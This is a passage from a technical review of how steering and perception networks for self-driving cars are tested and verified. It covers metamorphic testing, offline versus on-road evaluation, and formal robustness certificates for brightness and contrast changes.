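Because DeepRoad compares a network with itself, it would also never flag one that always outputs 0 degrees. Zhang and colleagues treat consistency as a measure of robustness, but Rwightman, the most consistent of their three networks, ranked below the other two in the steering contest.

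Rules can also come from traffic law. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations, each made up of a situation, a change and the expected response. Such a relation could require a car on an open road to slow down when rain starts, but it can be wrong if the car is already crawling in traffic and has no reason to slow further. Metamorphic relations can also help after a search has finished. Han and Zhou used them to separate real faults from false alarms among automatically generated driving scenarios, according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025).

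### Ten stray points in Apollo

One of the best-founded metamorphic relations concerns lidar. In 2018 two researchers tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which discards lidar points outside the road area before it looks for obstacles. They reasoned that a few extra points outside that area, such as those from dust or an insect, should never stop Apollo from detecting an obstacle on the road.

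They took 1,000 recorded lidar frames, each with more than 100,000 points, and scattered random points outside the road area. Apollo detected fewer obstacles in 2.7% of the frames with 10 extra points, 12.1% with 100, and 33.5% with 1,000. In one frame, Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian after they added 10 points. They reported the fault on 10 March 2018, and Baidu's team confirmed it nine days later.

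This relation is stronger than "steer the same in fog" because it follows from Baidu's description of how the filter should work and doesn't depend on how convincing a picture looks. But the researchers checked only whether the number of obstacles fell. If one real car vanished and one phantom car appeared, the count would stay the same and they would miss the fault. A falling count could also be a false alarm if the obstacle that vanished was a phantom. They also left out the component that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, which might compensate for an obstacle missed in a single frame.

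### Can an unrealistic image prove anything?

If a network fails on a picture that no camera would record, the failure may come from the artificial parts of the picture and never happen on a road. Baresi and colleagues found a high failure count for their least realistic strategy, which gives this objection some support. The objection rules out using such failures to estimate how often a car will go wrong.

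Crude edits can still expose a dependence that matters in real weather, such as a network that steers by the brightness of the verge instead of the lane line, and a developer can then look for the same dependence in real recordings. They may also help repair a network, and there is some evidence of this from real driving. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that further training on computed disturbances made a steering network more robust to real rain, glare and sensor faults, though they used a single model and a 450-metre street without lane markings. Tian and colleagues had also reported gains from retraining, but they tested the retrained network on fog and rain made with the same filters, which can't show that it would do better in real weather.

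A successful repair shows that the artificial images had something in common with real rain, but the network might still have handled many of the flagged scenes correctly in real weather. To check the flagged failures, a tester needs recordings of the same road in clear air and in real fog. The tester can add artificial fog to the clear recording, run the network on all three versions and compare the errors. Errors that appear in both kinds of fog are evidence that the artificial fog is realistic. If errors appear only in the artificial fog, the generator probably caused them, and if they appear only in the real fog, it has left out something important.

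Traffic and the car's position differ between two drives, so the comparison needs many scenes. It also needs a control in which the generator redraws the clear recording without adding fog. The planning test by Wang and colleagues includes this control, and their 70% pass rate shows how much of the difference can come from the generator alone. But for rain and night, they compared the generated clips with the original recordings, not with real footage of the same places in rain or at night.

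## Do errors on recorded images predict errors on the road?

DeepTest flagged 6,339 steering errors without driving a car. The number that would have ended in a lane departure depends on how the errors add up over time and how the network reacts once the car has strayed, which offline tests don't measure.

### Two networks with the same error

Suppose two networks each steer the front wheels wrongly by 1 degree on every frame of a straight road. One always errs to the left, and the other alternates between left and right from frame to frame. Offline, they score the same, with a mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring direction) of 1 degree and a mean squared error of 1.

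On the road they differ greatly. A wrong wheel angle turns the car, and the turned car then moves sideways faster and faster. For small angles, the distance is roughly

sideways distance = v²·δ·t² / (2L)

where v is the speed, δ the steering error in radians, t the time and L the wheelbase. For a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase at 30 km/h, and a camera that takes 20 frames per second, the results are:

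| Time | Always left | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 22 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 seconds | 87 cm | 2 cm |
| 3 seconds | 195 cm | 3 cm |

A brief steering error does little harm. An error of 5 degrees on a single frame leaves the car pointing about 0.75 degrees off course, so it drifts 11 centimetres sideways per second until the network corrects its heading. DeepTest would flag that frame if its tolerance was 3.4 degrees, the most likely value. With the same tolerance, it would pass a network that steered 3 degrees too far left on every frame, although that car would be 2.6 metres off its path after two seconds.

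The calculation leaves out the network's corrections. If the network steers back by 2 degrees for every metre the car is off-centre, a steady 1-degree error pushes the car only half a metre to the side, where the correction cancels the error. If it steers back by only half a degree per metre, the two cancel at 2 metres, outside the lane. Recordings of a human driver can't show how strong this correction is, because the human kept the car near the middle.

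### Letting the networks drive a simulated car

Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, using networks from the Udacity contest. For each scenario, the simulator produced a recording with the correct steering angles. They ran a network on that recording, then let it drive the same scenario. The network failed the test on the recording if its average error reached 2.5 degrees, and it failed the driving test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

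In 50 scenarios, the two tests disagreed 44% of the time for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues later extended the study to 90 scenarios and added Komanda, the winner of the contest:

| Network | Disagreement | Passed offline, failed driving | Failed offline, passed driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 45.5% | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 63.3% | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 60.0% | 53 | 1 |

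In almost all the disagreements, the offline test missed a failure. In the two exceptions, the road was so short that the car reached the end before drifting far enough to fail. In one of the missed failures, the error stayed below 1 degree on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 runs that failed offline also failed when the network drove, so a bad offline result was a reliable warning. Passing offline meant very little, since 150 of the 194 runs that passed also failed the driving test. The networks failed 83% of the driving tests overall, so predicting failure every time would have been right more often than the offline test. They had learned from real, sunny roads, and the scenarios included simulated rain, snow and fog.

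The 2.5-degree limit may have been too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it by assuming that a car with this error at 30 km/h moves about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. That is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but if its front wheels are 2.5 degrees off, it follows a curve and moves about 4 metres sideways. A stricter limit would have caught some of the missed failures, though the researchers report that halving it still left many disagreements.

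They also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which offline tests could safely replace driving. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule they found correctly predicted whether offline and driving tests would agree only 71% of the time, and it applied to one network.

Codevilla and colleagues (2018) had also found a weak link between offline error and driving quality. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, the link was stronger when the test data included images from cameras pointing left and right, and when the score was the mean absolute error instead of the mean squared error. The extra images probably help because they resemble the view from a car that has turned off course.

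### Does the disagreement come from averaging?

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella argued that much of the disagreement came from the method. An average over a whole scenario can hide a short run of bad steering. If a network is 1 degree off for 17 seconds and 10 degrees off for the last 3, its average error is 2.35 degrees, and it passes. The correct angles also came from an autopilot that stayed in its lane, so they did not correspond to the images the network received as it drifted.

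The replication therefore used only the 3 seconds before the car left the road. For each frame, the researchers took the correct steering angle from the most similar-looking training image of the same part of the track. They tested Autumn and Chauffeur in simulation and on a radio-controlled car, both on an 11-metre track. Each network had 18 cases in which altered images had sent the car off the road and 18 undisturbed cases.

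With this method, the offline and driving results agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in simulation, and in 83% for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur on the physical car. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole lap instead, the simulated offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. With the 3-second window, it missed 2 of Autumn's and none of Chauffeur's.

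These results conflict with the original study less than they seem to. A tester can find the last 3 seconds before a failure only by letting the car fail. The replication shows that large steering errors usually come before a departure from the road, but not that a recording made beforehand would have predicted it. The safe cases were also easy, because none of them contained altered images. A harder test would include cases where the car drove safely despite altered images, since false alarms are most likely there. Even without such cases, on the physical car the offline test raised false alarms in 4 of Autumn's 18 safe cases and 5 of Chauffeur's. In one false alarm, the human driver had corrected the car's path after a bend, while the network steered almost straight, which was just as safe.

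### From a simulated car to a small real one

A simulated drive can also be misleading. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real-world run. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured this gap using a one-sixteenth-scale car and a digital copy of the car and its track. They trained each of three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) twice, once on real laps and once on simulated ones.

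On undisturbed laps, steering angles in the simulator and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable. The car's sideways position differed for all three networks, and the real car took sharper, less smooth paths. A tester who compared only steering angles would have concluded that the simulator matched the real car. The researchers suggest that noise in real images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response may explain the different paths.

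They then altered the live images in 19 ways at five levels of strength, which gave 285 pairs of laps. In 58% of the pairs the result was equally severe in both settings, in 27% it was worse on the real car, and in 15% it was worse in the simulator. The gap was large for changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation, where 18 of 45 laps succeeded in the simulator but only 7 of 45 on the real car. Epoch did equally well in both, so the whole gap came from DAVE-2 and Chauffeur.

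Of 86 altered laps that had succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose which laps to repeat on the real car. They ran the network many times on each image with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the steering angles. Repeating only the laps with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and skipped 44 laps. The method might do worse on new laps, because they set the cut-off on the same laps they used to judge it.

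### A Volkswagen Passat on a public street

In the fullest comparison so far, Lambertenghi and colleagues used a full-size car and applied 72 transformations, 41 to camera images and 31 to lidar data, in three stages. They first altered recordings, then measured whether the car's own computer could apply the changes fast enough, and finally altered the live sensor data while the car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove itself at 20 km/h. It drove on a 450-metre street with parked cars, three bends and no lane markings. The camera tests used a shorter part of the street with two turns.

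The camera network was a small one modelled on DAVE-2 and trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. For the offline test, the researchers altered 3,840 images recorded on a cloudy day and compared the network's steering angle on each altered image with its angle on the original. The offline error therefore measures how much a transformation changes the steering, not how accurate the steering is. The angles appear to be in radians at the steering wheel, so a mean squared error of 0.07 means a typical change of about 15 degrees there, or roughly 1 degree at the front wheels.

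The second stage left out some of the most relevant conditions. A new image arrived every 33 milliseconds, but computing the fog took 288 milliseconds on average, the rain 40, and the noise that imitates the random arrival of photons 48, so none of these effects was tested in driving.

On the road, the researchers started each transformation at the highest of five levels. If the car failed, they lowered the level until the car succeeded. The car failed if it left its path, hit something or steered too wildly to set off.

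| Transformation | Average offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at levels 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Rain | 1.26 | Too slow to drive |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Passed at level 5 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | Failed only at level 5 |
| Fog | 0.48 | Too slow to drive |
| Blur like frosted glass | 0.23 | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Brightening | 0.07 | Passed at level 5 |
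| Contrast change | 0.05 | Passed at level 5 |

In the offline test, raindrops changed the steering far more than the frosted-glass blur did, yet the car completed the route with raindrops and failed with the blur. In glare, the car typically got about halfway and then turned too little in a bend. The same network also failed all three runs in real low sun before the researchers retrained it, which gives the glare result some support.

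The car could complete the route and still drive poorly. When the researchers equalized the histogram of each image, it finished, but its steering jittered more than under any other camera transformation.

### How much does the offline score predict?

Lambertenghi and colleagues ranked each combination of transformation and level twice, by offline error and by failure rate on the road. The rank correlation was 0.56, so one ranking accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other. None of the five worst combinations offline was among the five worst on the road. They conclude that offline measurements give limited guidance and don't reliably identify the most harmful transformations.

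The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers appear to have driven each combination about once, so its failure rate is either 0 or 100%. In the outcomes they list, 36 camera combinations failed, so dozens tie for worst and the top five depends on how the ties are broken.

In the published results, 15 of the 36 camera transformations that the car drove with caused a failure at the highest level. Thirteen of these were among the 18 transformations with the larger average offline errors. The other two were pixelation and a filter that keeps only fine detail. So for this network, the offline score separated risky transformations from mild ones fairly well, but it ranked the risky ones poorly. A tester could use it to decide which transformations to drive with first, but relying on it alone to judge transformations safe would have missed the two exceptions, one of which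 ended in a collision after 96% of the route.

The car's location also mattered. The camera failures clustered in five places, three of them in the middle of the route, where the car had to turn and then pass parked cars. An error that is harmless on a straight stretch can cause a collision there, but an average over the whole recording gives both errors the same weight.

The link was even weaker in the lidar tests, which used a modular system that groups lidar points into objects and plans a path around them. The share of objects lost offline had a correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate. Adding random spikes of noise to the points left 96% of the objects detectable, but the car failed at all three levels. Thinning out the points left only 74% detectable, but the car passed even at the highest level. During real runs, the researchers saw vehicles briefly vanish from the system's detections,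 which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. A simplified lidar fog, which discards distant points more often than near ones, caused a collision at every level.

### One street, one network, one speed

The Passat results cover one car and one small steering network, which was trained on the same street where it was tested, although the researchers recorded the training drives in autumn and ran the tests in winter, with different parked cars. Training on the same street may partly explain why the network coped with strong brightening, while all three networks on the one-sixteenth-scale car usually failed in altered light. The changes in light may also have differed in strength between the two experiments.

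The glare and darkness in the altered images were also still computed. Driving with these images tests how errors build up on a real car, but not whether the images match what a camera records in real glare or darkness.

The results may also not hold at higher speeds. The formula for sideways drift makes the distance grow with the square of the speed, so the same steering error moves a car 25 times as far at 100 km/h as at 20 km/h in the same time. A transformation under which the Passat stayed in its lane on a quiet street could still send it out of its lane on a motorway.

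## What can be proved about a network when brightness changes?

Lambertenghi and colleagues drove the Passat with at most five strengths of each image change, so their tests don't show what the car would do at the strengths in between. Failures don't necessarily increase steadily with strength. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, shifted the brightness of photographs one pixel value at a time and found no obvious pattern in the shifts at which an image classifier failed. A network could pass at a shift of 40, fail at 41 and pass again at 42. To rule out such failures, researchers must show that the network passes at every shift in a range, which they can sometimes prove.

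For a steering network f and a recorded image x, the statement could be:

for every β from −100 to 100: |f(clip(x + β)) − f(x)| ≤ t

Clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, and t is the largest change in steering angle that the tester accepts. Pei and colleagues call a network that meets this condition "locally t-safe" for the image x. Local safety covers only x and its brighter and darker copies. A network is globally safe if the condition holds for every possible image, which they describe as much harder to achieve.

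A robustness certificate is a proof that the network's output stays within limits over a declared set of inputs. Some methods establish this only with a stated probability. The certificate is not an approval of the vehicle, and it doesn't show that the original steering angle was right.

### Why independent pixel changes fit badly

Researchers developed most proof methods to guard against adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image slightly to fool a network. The proofs usually cover every image made by raising or lowering each pixel's value by at most ε, independently of the others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that several image tasks in the latest contest between verification tools used an ε between 1/255 and 8/255, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

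A brightness shift of 100 moves pixels by up to 100/255, so ε must be at least that large to include it. But with ε = 100/255, a road at 120 and a lane line at 230 can both become 175, which erases the line. Real brightening by 100 would give 220 and 255 and keep the line visible. No network could find the right steering angle in the erased image, so the statement is false for reasons unrelated to brightness, and no method can prove it. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), who prove limits for small steering networks in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, make the same objection for night, since a set of independent changes large enough to include a night image also contains images that no camera could form.

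A disturbance family is a mathematically described set of images covering every strength of a disturbance. For brightness, varying a single number generates the whole family, however many pixels the image has.

### Two pixels and one shift

A tiny example shows how much this matters. Take an image with two pixels, on the scale from 0 to 1, and brighten both by the same amount b:

p1 = 0.2 + b, p2 = 0.5 + b, with b anywhere from 0 to 0.4

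The largest shift, 0.4, is about 102 on the 8-bit scale. Neither pixel exceeds 0.9, so nothing clips. The network has two neurons, which compute

z1 = p2 − 2·p1 + 0.2 and z2 = 2·p1 − p2

and its output is ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), where ReLU is the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 0.35.

The exact answer is easy to find here. Substituting the pixels gives z1 = 0.3 − b and z2 = b − 0.1. The output starts at 0.3 when b = 0, falls to 0.2 at b = 0.1, stays there until b = 0.3 and rises back to 0.3 at b = 0.4. The true range is therefore 0.2 to 0.3, and the property holds. In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody can trace every piece of the curve, so verifiers use bound propagation, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network and returns a range guaranteed to contain every possible output.

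The simplest version uses intervals and lets the two pixels vary independently, with p1 between 0.2 and 0.6 and p2 between 0.5 and 0.9. z1 is largest when p2 is largest and p1 is smallest, which gives 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. The opposite case gives its smallest value, 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.5. The second neuron has the same range. After the activation function, each lies between 0 and 0.7, so the output lies between 0 and 1.4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove a limit of 0.35.

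Using the shared b gives better bounds. Both z1 = 0.3 − b and z2 = b − 0.1 then lie between −0.1 and 0.3, so the output lies between 0 and 0.6. This still doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because the calculation adds the largest value of z1, at b = 0, to the largest value of z2, at b = 0.4, and no single image has both.

Splitting the range of b reduces this error:

| Range of b | ReLU(z1) | ReLU(z2) | Output |
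|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Together the four parts bound the output between 0.1 and 0.3. This is the only one of the interval calculations that proves the limit of 0.35. Splitting takes little computation here because there is only one number to split. With 10,000 independent pixels, cutting each pixel's range in half would produce 2^10,000 cases.

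### Lines instead of intervals

Interval bounds don't capture how neurons' values change together. In the example, z1 falls exactly as fast as z2 rises, but the intervals give only the lowest and highest value of each. CROWN, a 2018 method, preserves this relationship by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines.

The activation function bends at zero, so a neuron whose input can be either negative or positive needs two lines. For an input z between −0.1 and 0.3, the upper line connects the two end points of the curve, (−0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). Its slope is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so

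ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75·z + 0.075

For the lower line, any slope from 0 to 1 through the origin is valid. With a slope of 1,

ReLU(z) ≥ z

CROWN then adds the lines and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the input remains. The upper bound on the output is

0.75·(0.3 − b) + 0.75·(b − 0.1) + 0.15 = 0.3

and the lower bound is (0.3 − b) + (b − 0.1) = 0.2. The shift b cancels in both. One calculation gives the exact range, 0.2 to 0.3, and proves the property without any splitting.

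The proof failed because the pixels were treated as independent, not merely because the arithmetic was crude. If p1 and p2 move separately, the same linear bounds give an output range of 0.2 to 0.7. That range is also exact, because pixel values of 0.2 and 0.9 produce an output of 0.7. Even a perfect verifier therefore could not prove the limit of 0.35 for pixels that move separately. But no brightness shift turns 0.2 and 0.5 into 0.2 and 0.9.

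The linear bounds are exact in this example because z1 and z2 always add up to 0.2. In larger networks, the gap between the lines and the curve widens from layer to layer. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the current successor, reduces this gap, mainly by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the final bound and by using branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. (The Greek letters in its name are unrelated to contrast and brightness.) A case might assume that a particular neuron is active or that it is inactive. Either assumption removes the bend and makes the bounds on that neuron exact. The example has two such neurons and so four cases, one of which is impossible because z1 and z2 cannot both be negative. With 50 such neurons there are about 10^15 cases, so a verifier depends on bounds that settle most of them in groups.

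### Putting the brightness change inside the network

Verification tools take a network and a range for each of its inputs. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) applies them to brightness with a method called Semantify-NN, which adds a layer in front of the network. The added layer takes the brightness change b and the contrast change c as inputs and computes the altered image from them. The pixels of the recorded image are constants inside that layer, so each image has its own extended network.

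The layer can include clipping exactly, because two activation functions are enough to build it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the altered pixel is

ReLU((1 + c)·x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)·x + b − 1)

For a lane line at 0.9, with b = 0.4 and no change in contrast, this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, the clipped value. If the sum is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and clipping leaves the sum unchanged. If the sum is negative, both terms are zero and the pixel is black.

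Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with 200 images each. One experiment changed the lightness, a measure of brightness in which 0 turns a picture black and 1 turns it white. For a traffic-sign classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, the largest change they could certify depended heavily on how they described the set of images:

| Description of the lightness change | Average certified change |
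|---|---|
| One range shared by all pixels, each moving independently | 0.0025 |
| A separate range for each pixel, each moving independently | 0.005 |
| Added layer | 0.134 |
| Added layer, with the range of lightness split | 0.332 |

They also tried many values, and the smallest change they found that made the network give a wrong answer averaged 0.365. The true limit therefore lies between 0.332 and 0.365, a narrow gap for a proof. The first row of the table shows how little the usual method could have certified with the same network.

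The range of brightness shifts must be split even with the added layer. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every average of those images. Without clipping, this adds no extra images, since the average of two brightened copies is itself a brightened copy. With clipping, the average may be an image that brightening never produces. For example, if a road and line have pixel values (120, 230), brightening by 100 gives (220, 255). The midpoint of the two is (170, 242.5), but brightening by 50 gives (170, 255). A single pass has to prove the property for these extra images too, and it may fail because of them. Over a shorter range of shifts, they are closer to the real brightened images.

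The researchers needed only a few splits for changes in colour and lightness. For rotation, which moves every pixel along a curve, they estimated that good results on small photographs would need about 40,000 splits, so they developed a way to share most of the calculation between the parts.

### Checking every image instead

Whether a brightness change can be verified by trying every value depends on which pixel values the network accepts. An 8-bit image contains only whole numbers, so a shift of 40.2 gives the same image as a shift of 40 once the software has rounded the result. Pei and colleagues could therefore try every shift that produces a different image. If the network accepts pixel values with any number of decimal places, there is always another shift between any two, which is the reason Mohapatra and colleagues gave two years later for writing that nobody can verify a brightness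 change by trying all its values.

The tool VeriVis tests each distinct image that a brightness change can produce. For shifts from −100 to 100, there are 200 altered images besides the original. If the network passes on all of them, that is a complete proof for that image and range, with no need to bound or approximate the network's outputs. The method also works when the network's weights are secret, because it needs only the outputs. The VeriVis study covered commercial image-recognition services as well as steering networks.

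Contrast requires more checks than brightness. As the gain multiplying a pixel value n increases, the stored result changes only when the product reaches a new whole number m, at a gain of m/n. Pei and colleagues find at most 32,512 such gains between 0.5 and 2, counting equal fractions such as 1/2 and 2/4 separately.

The list is complete only if the software discards the fraction. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, the list omits some images. At a gain of 1.003, for example, a pixel of 250 becomes 250.75 and rounds to 251, while a pixel of 130 becomes 130.39 and rounds to 130. The next gain on the list after 1 is 255/254, about 1.0039, which changes both pixels. Listing the gains at (m + ½)/n, where the rounded values jump, would include the missing images and keep the list finite.

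VeriVis tested Rambo, one of the networks in DeepTest, and three versions of the DAVE-2 steering network. It counted a failure when the steering output moved by more than 0.1 from the network's own output on the original image. On DeepTest's uncertain scale, that is 2.5 degrees at the front wheels. Averaged over ten images, the numbers of failing settings were:

| Network | Brightness (of 200) | Contrast (of up to 32,512) |
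|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 90 | 11,936 |
| DAVE-2, original version | 36 | 11,294 |
| DAVE-2, different starting weights | 79 | 18,452 |
| DAVE-2, with dropout | 56 | 5,769 |

Rambo failed at 45% of the brightness settings in VeriVis, but it had only 15 brightness errors and no contrast errors in DeepTest's main results. Unlike DeepTest, VeriVis also darkened images and lowered their contrast, and it did not filter out the hardest settings. How VeriVis altered Rambo's successive frames may also matter, since Rambo steers by the difference between them.

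The paper's best-known figure is that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average. This is the average of four shares, from 28.5% to 34.6%, for one image classifier under two kinds of thickening and thinning of bright areas, smoothing and mirror reflection. It does not cover brightness changes or steering. The classifier gave the right answer for 70.7% of the original images, so many images that it recognised correctly had at least one altered copy on which it failed.

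On a laptop with a graphics card, checking one image for Rambo took 1.6 seconds under brightness changes and 75 seconds under contrast changes. Checking every combination of the 200 brightness shifts and 32,512 contrast gains would take about 200 times as long as checking contrast alone, or about four hours per frame, and one minute of video at 20 frames per second has 1,200 frames.

### Certificates with a probability

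Randomised smoothing changes the classifier, so it needs neither the search through cases nor the list of images. The smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs the original network on each and gives the most frequent answer. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) match the random changes to the disturbance, using random shifts for brightness and random gains for contrast.

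For brightness alone, suppose that the random shifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the network gives the leading class to at least a share pA of the copies, and any other class to at most pB, then the smoothed answer cannot change for any shift b with

|b| < (τ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With τ = 0.3, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certificate covers every brightness shift up to 0.38, or about 98 on the 8-bit scale.

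The guarantee comes from the overlap between two bell curves. If someone brightens the smoothed classifier's input image by 0.2, the random brightness shifts center on 0.2 instead of 0. Most of the resulting images are the same as before, but in different proportions. Whatever the network does on the rest, the leading class's share can fall from 0.9 to no lower than 0.73. At a shift of 0.38, it can fall to 0.5, and another class could draw level. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it works for very large networks.

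Li and colleagues estimate the classifier's true shares from 100,000 random copies of each image. They allow a 0.1% chance that these random draws make the network look more consistent than it is. They can therefore state, with at least 99.9% confidence, that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every brightness and contrast change in the range. The 0.1% does not mean that the network fails at 0.1% of the brightness settings.

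On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Li and colleagues certified that a smoothed classifier stays correct on 61.4% of 500 test images under simultaneous brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%. An ordinary network of the same design classified 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly, but an attack that searched for bad combinations of brightness and contrast reduced this to 0%. The same kind of attack left the smoothed classifier correct on 68.4% of the images. The remaining gap is the 7% of images on which the smoothed classifier withstood the attack but could not be certified.

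For driving, the weakness of TSS is that it leaves out clipping. TSS describes the altered pixel as e^k·(x + b), where b is the brightness shift and e^k the contrast gain. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.4 turns a lane line at 0.9 into 1.3, which an 8-bit image cannot store, and a road at 0.5 into 0.9. The certificate covers a picture in which the line is still 0.4 brighter than the road. In the camera's picture, the line is clipped to 1 and is only 0.1 brighter. A shift of 0.4 clips every pixel above 0.6.

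Clipping is hard to add to the formula because the mathematics requires two changes in a row to equal one change of the same kind. A shift of 100 followed by a shift of −100 should return the original picture, but with clipping, a pixel of 230 becomes 255 and then 155.

Li and colleagues report that TSS certifies 97.6% of handwritten digits for brightness and contrast changes of up to 50%, while Semantify-NN certifies at most 74% for changes of 50% in brightness and only 5% in contrast. But Semantify-NN's certificates are unconditional, account for clipping and apply to the network itself instead of a smoothed version. TSS also certifies a class rather than a number, so to use it unchanged on a steering network, a developer would have to divide the angles into steps, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did for their coverage tests. The car would also have to run the network many times on each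 frame.

### How far verifiers scale

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, as it had every year since 2021. In the main part of the contest it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool that searches quickly for a counterexample and then tries CROWN's bounds without splitting into cases, managed 544 proofs. The difference is a rough measure of what several years of work on splitting and tighter bounds have added. In second place, with 3,108 tasks settled, came Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

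The 94% share of solved tasks partly reflects selection, because the teams choose tasks that today's tools have some chance of solving within minutes. In one set that deliberately included hard tasks, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60. The set used six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make proofs easier. Before the contest, the set's proposer had run the same verifier on 60,000 tasks with these networks, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 5% of all the tasks and on 14% of those for the hardest network.

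Training for provability also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had certificates for 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. At 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and had certificates for 35.5%. A change of 8 pixel values is small compared with the brightness shift of 100 in DeepTest.

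Network size alone does not determine whether a proof succeeds. The competition includes a classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants) and tasks that alter anything from one of its input values to all 150,528. Another set of tasks is more like Semantify-NN. A generator network turns five numbers, one of them the distance to a vehicle ahead, into a camera image, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier must check that the estimate matches the distance given to the generator for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. The joined networks have up to 68 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 tasks, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. This supports the idea that a proof can stay manageable when a few numbers describe the whole family of images, although the images here are only 32 or 64 pixels wide.

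Driving tasks in the contest are similarly small. One set tests whether classifiers still recognise German traffic signs in images of 30 to 64 pixels a side. Another tests whether at least one box from a reduced object detector still identifies the object in images of 52 by 52 pixels. Ghalan and colleagues proved limits for steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons.

Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers penalised 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Some tasks have known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch such mistakes. Many verifiers also treat a network's calculations as exact, but the computer in a car rounds every result, so a proof that leaves a margin of one millionth below the limit may not hold in the car. VeriVis avoids this problem because it runs the actual program.

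### Networks with a built-in limit

Developers can build a limit on how much the output changes into a network, instead of proving one after training. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025) trained networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit for segmentation, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

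The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. Let L be the most the network's output scores can change, measured the same way, per unit of change in the image. If the network's score for "road" at some pixel is 3, the next highest score is 1 and L = 1, then no change smaller than (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 can alter that label. Computing this bound takes one run of the network and one division.

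The method extends to the whole picture. An attacker has one budget for all the pixels, so in the worst case they change the weakest labels first. If four correctly labelled pixels have limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.5, the squares of the first three limits add up to 0.14, which is below the squared budget of 0.25. Adding the fourth brings the total to 0.39. At most three labels can change, so at least a quarter of the picture is certain to stay correct. More of a real image may stay correct, because there may be no single change that flips all three labels.

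Massena and colleagues certify street images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing. That would be fast enough for a car to calculate a certificate while driving. They cite an earlier smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per image on the same dataset.

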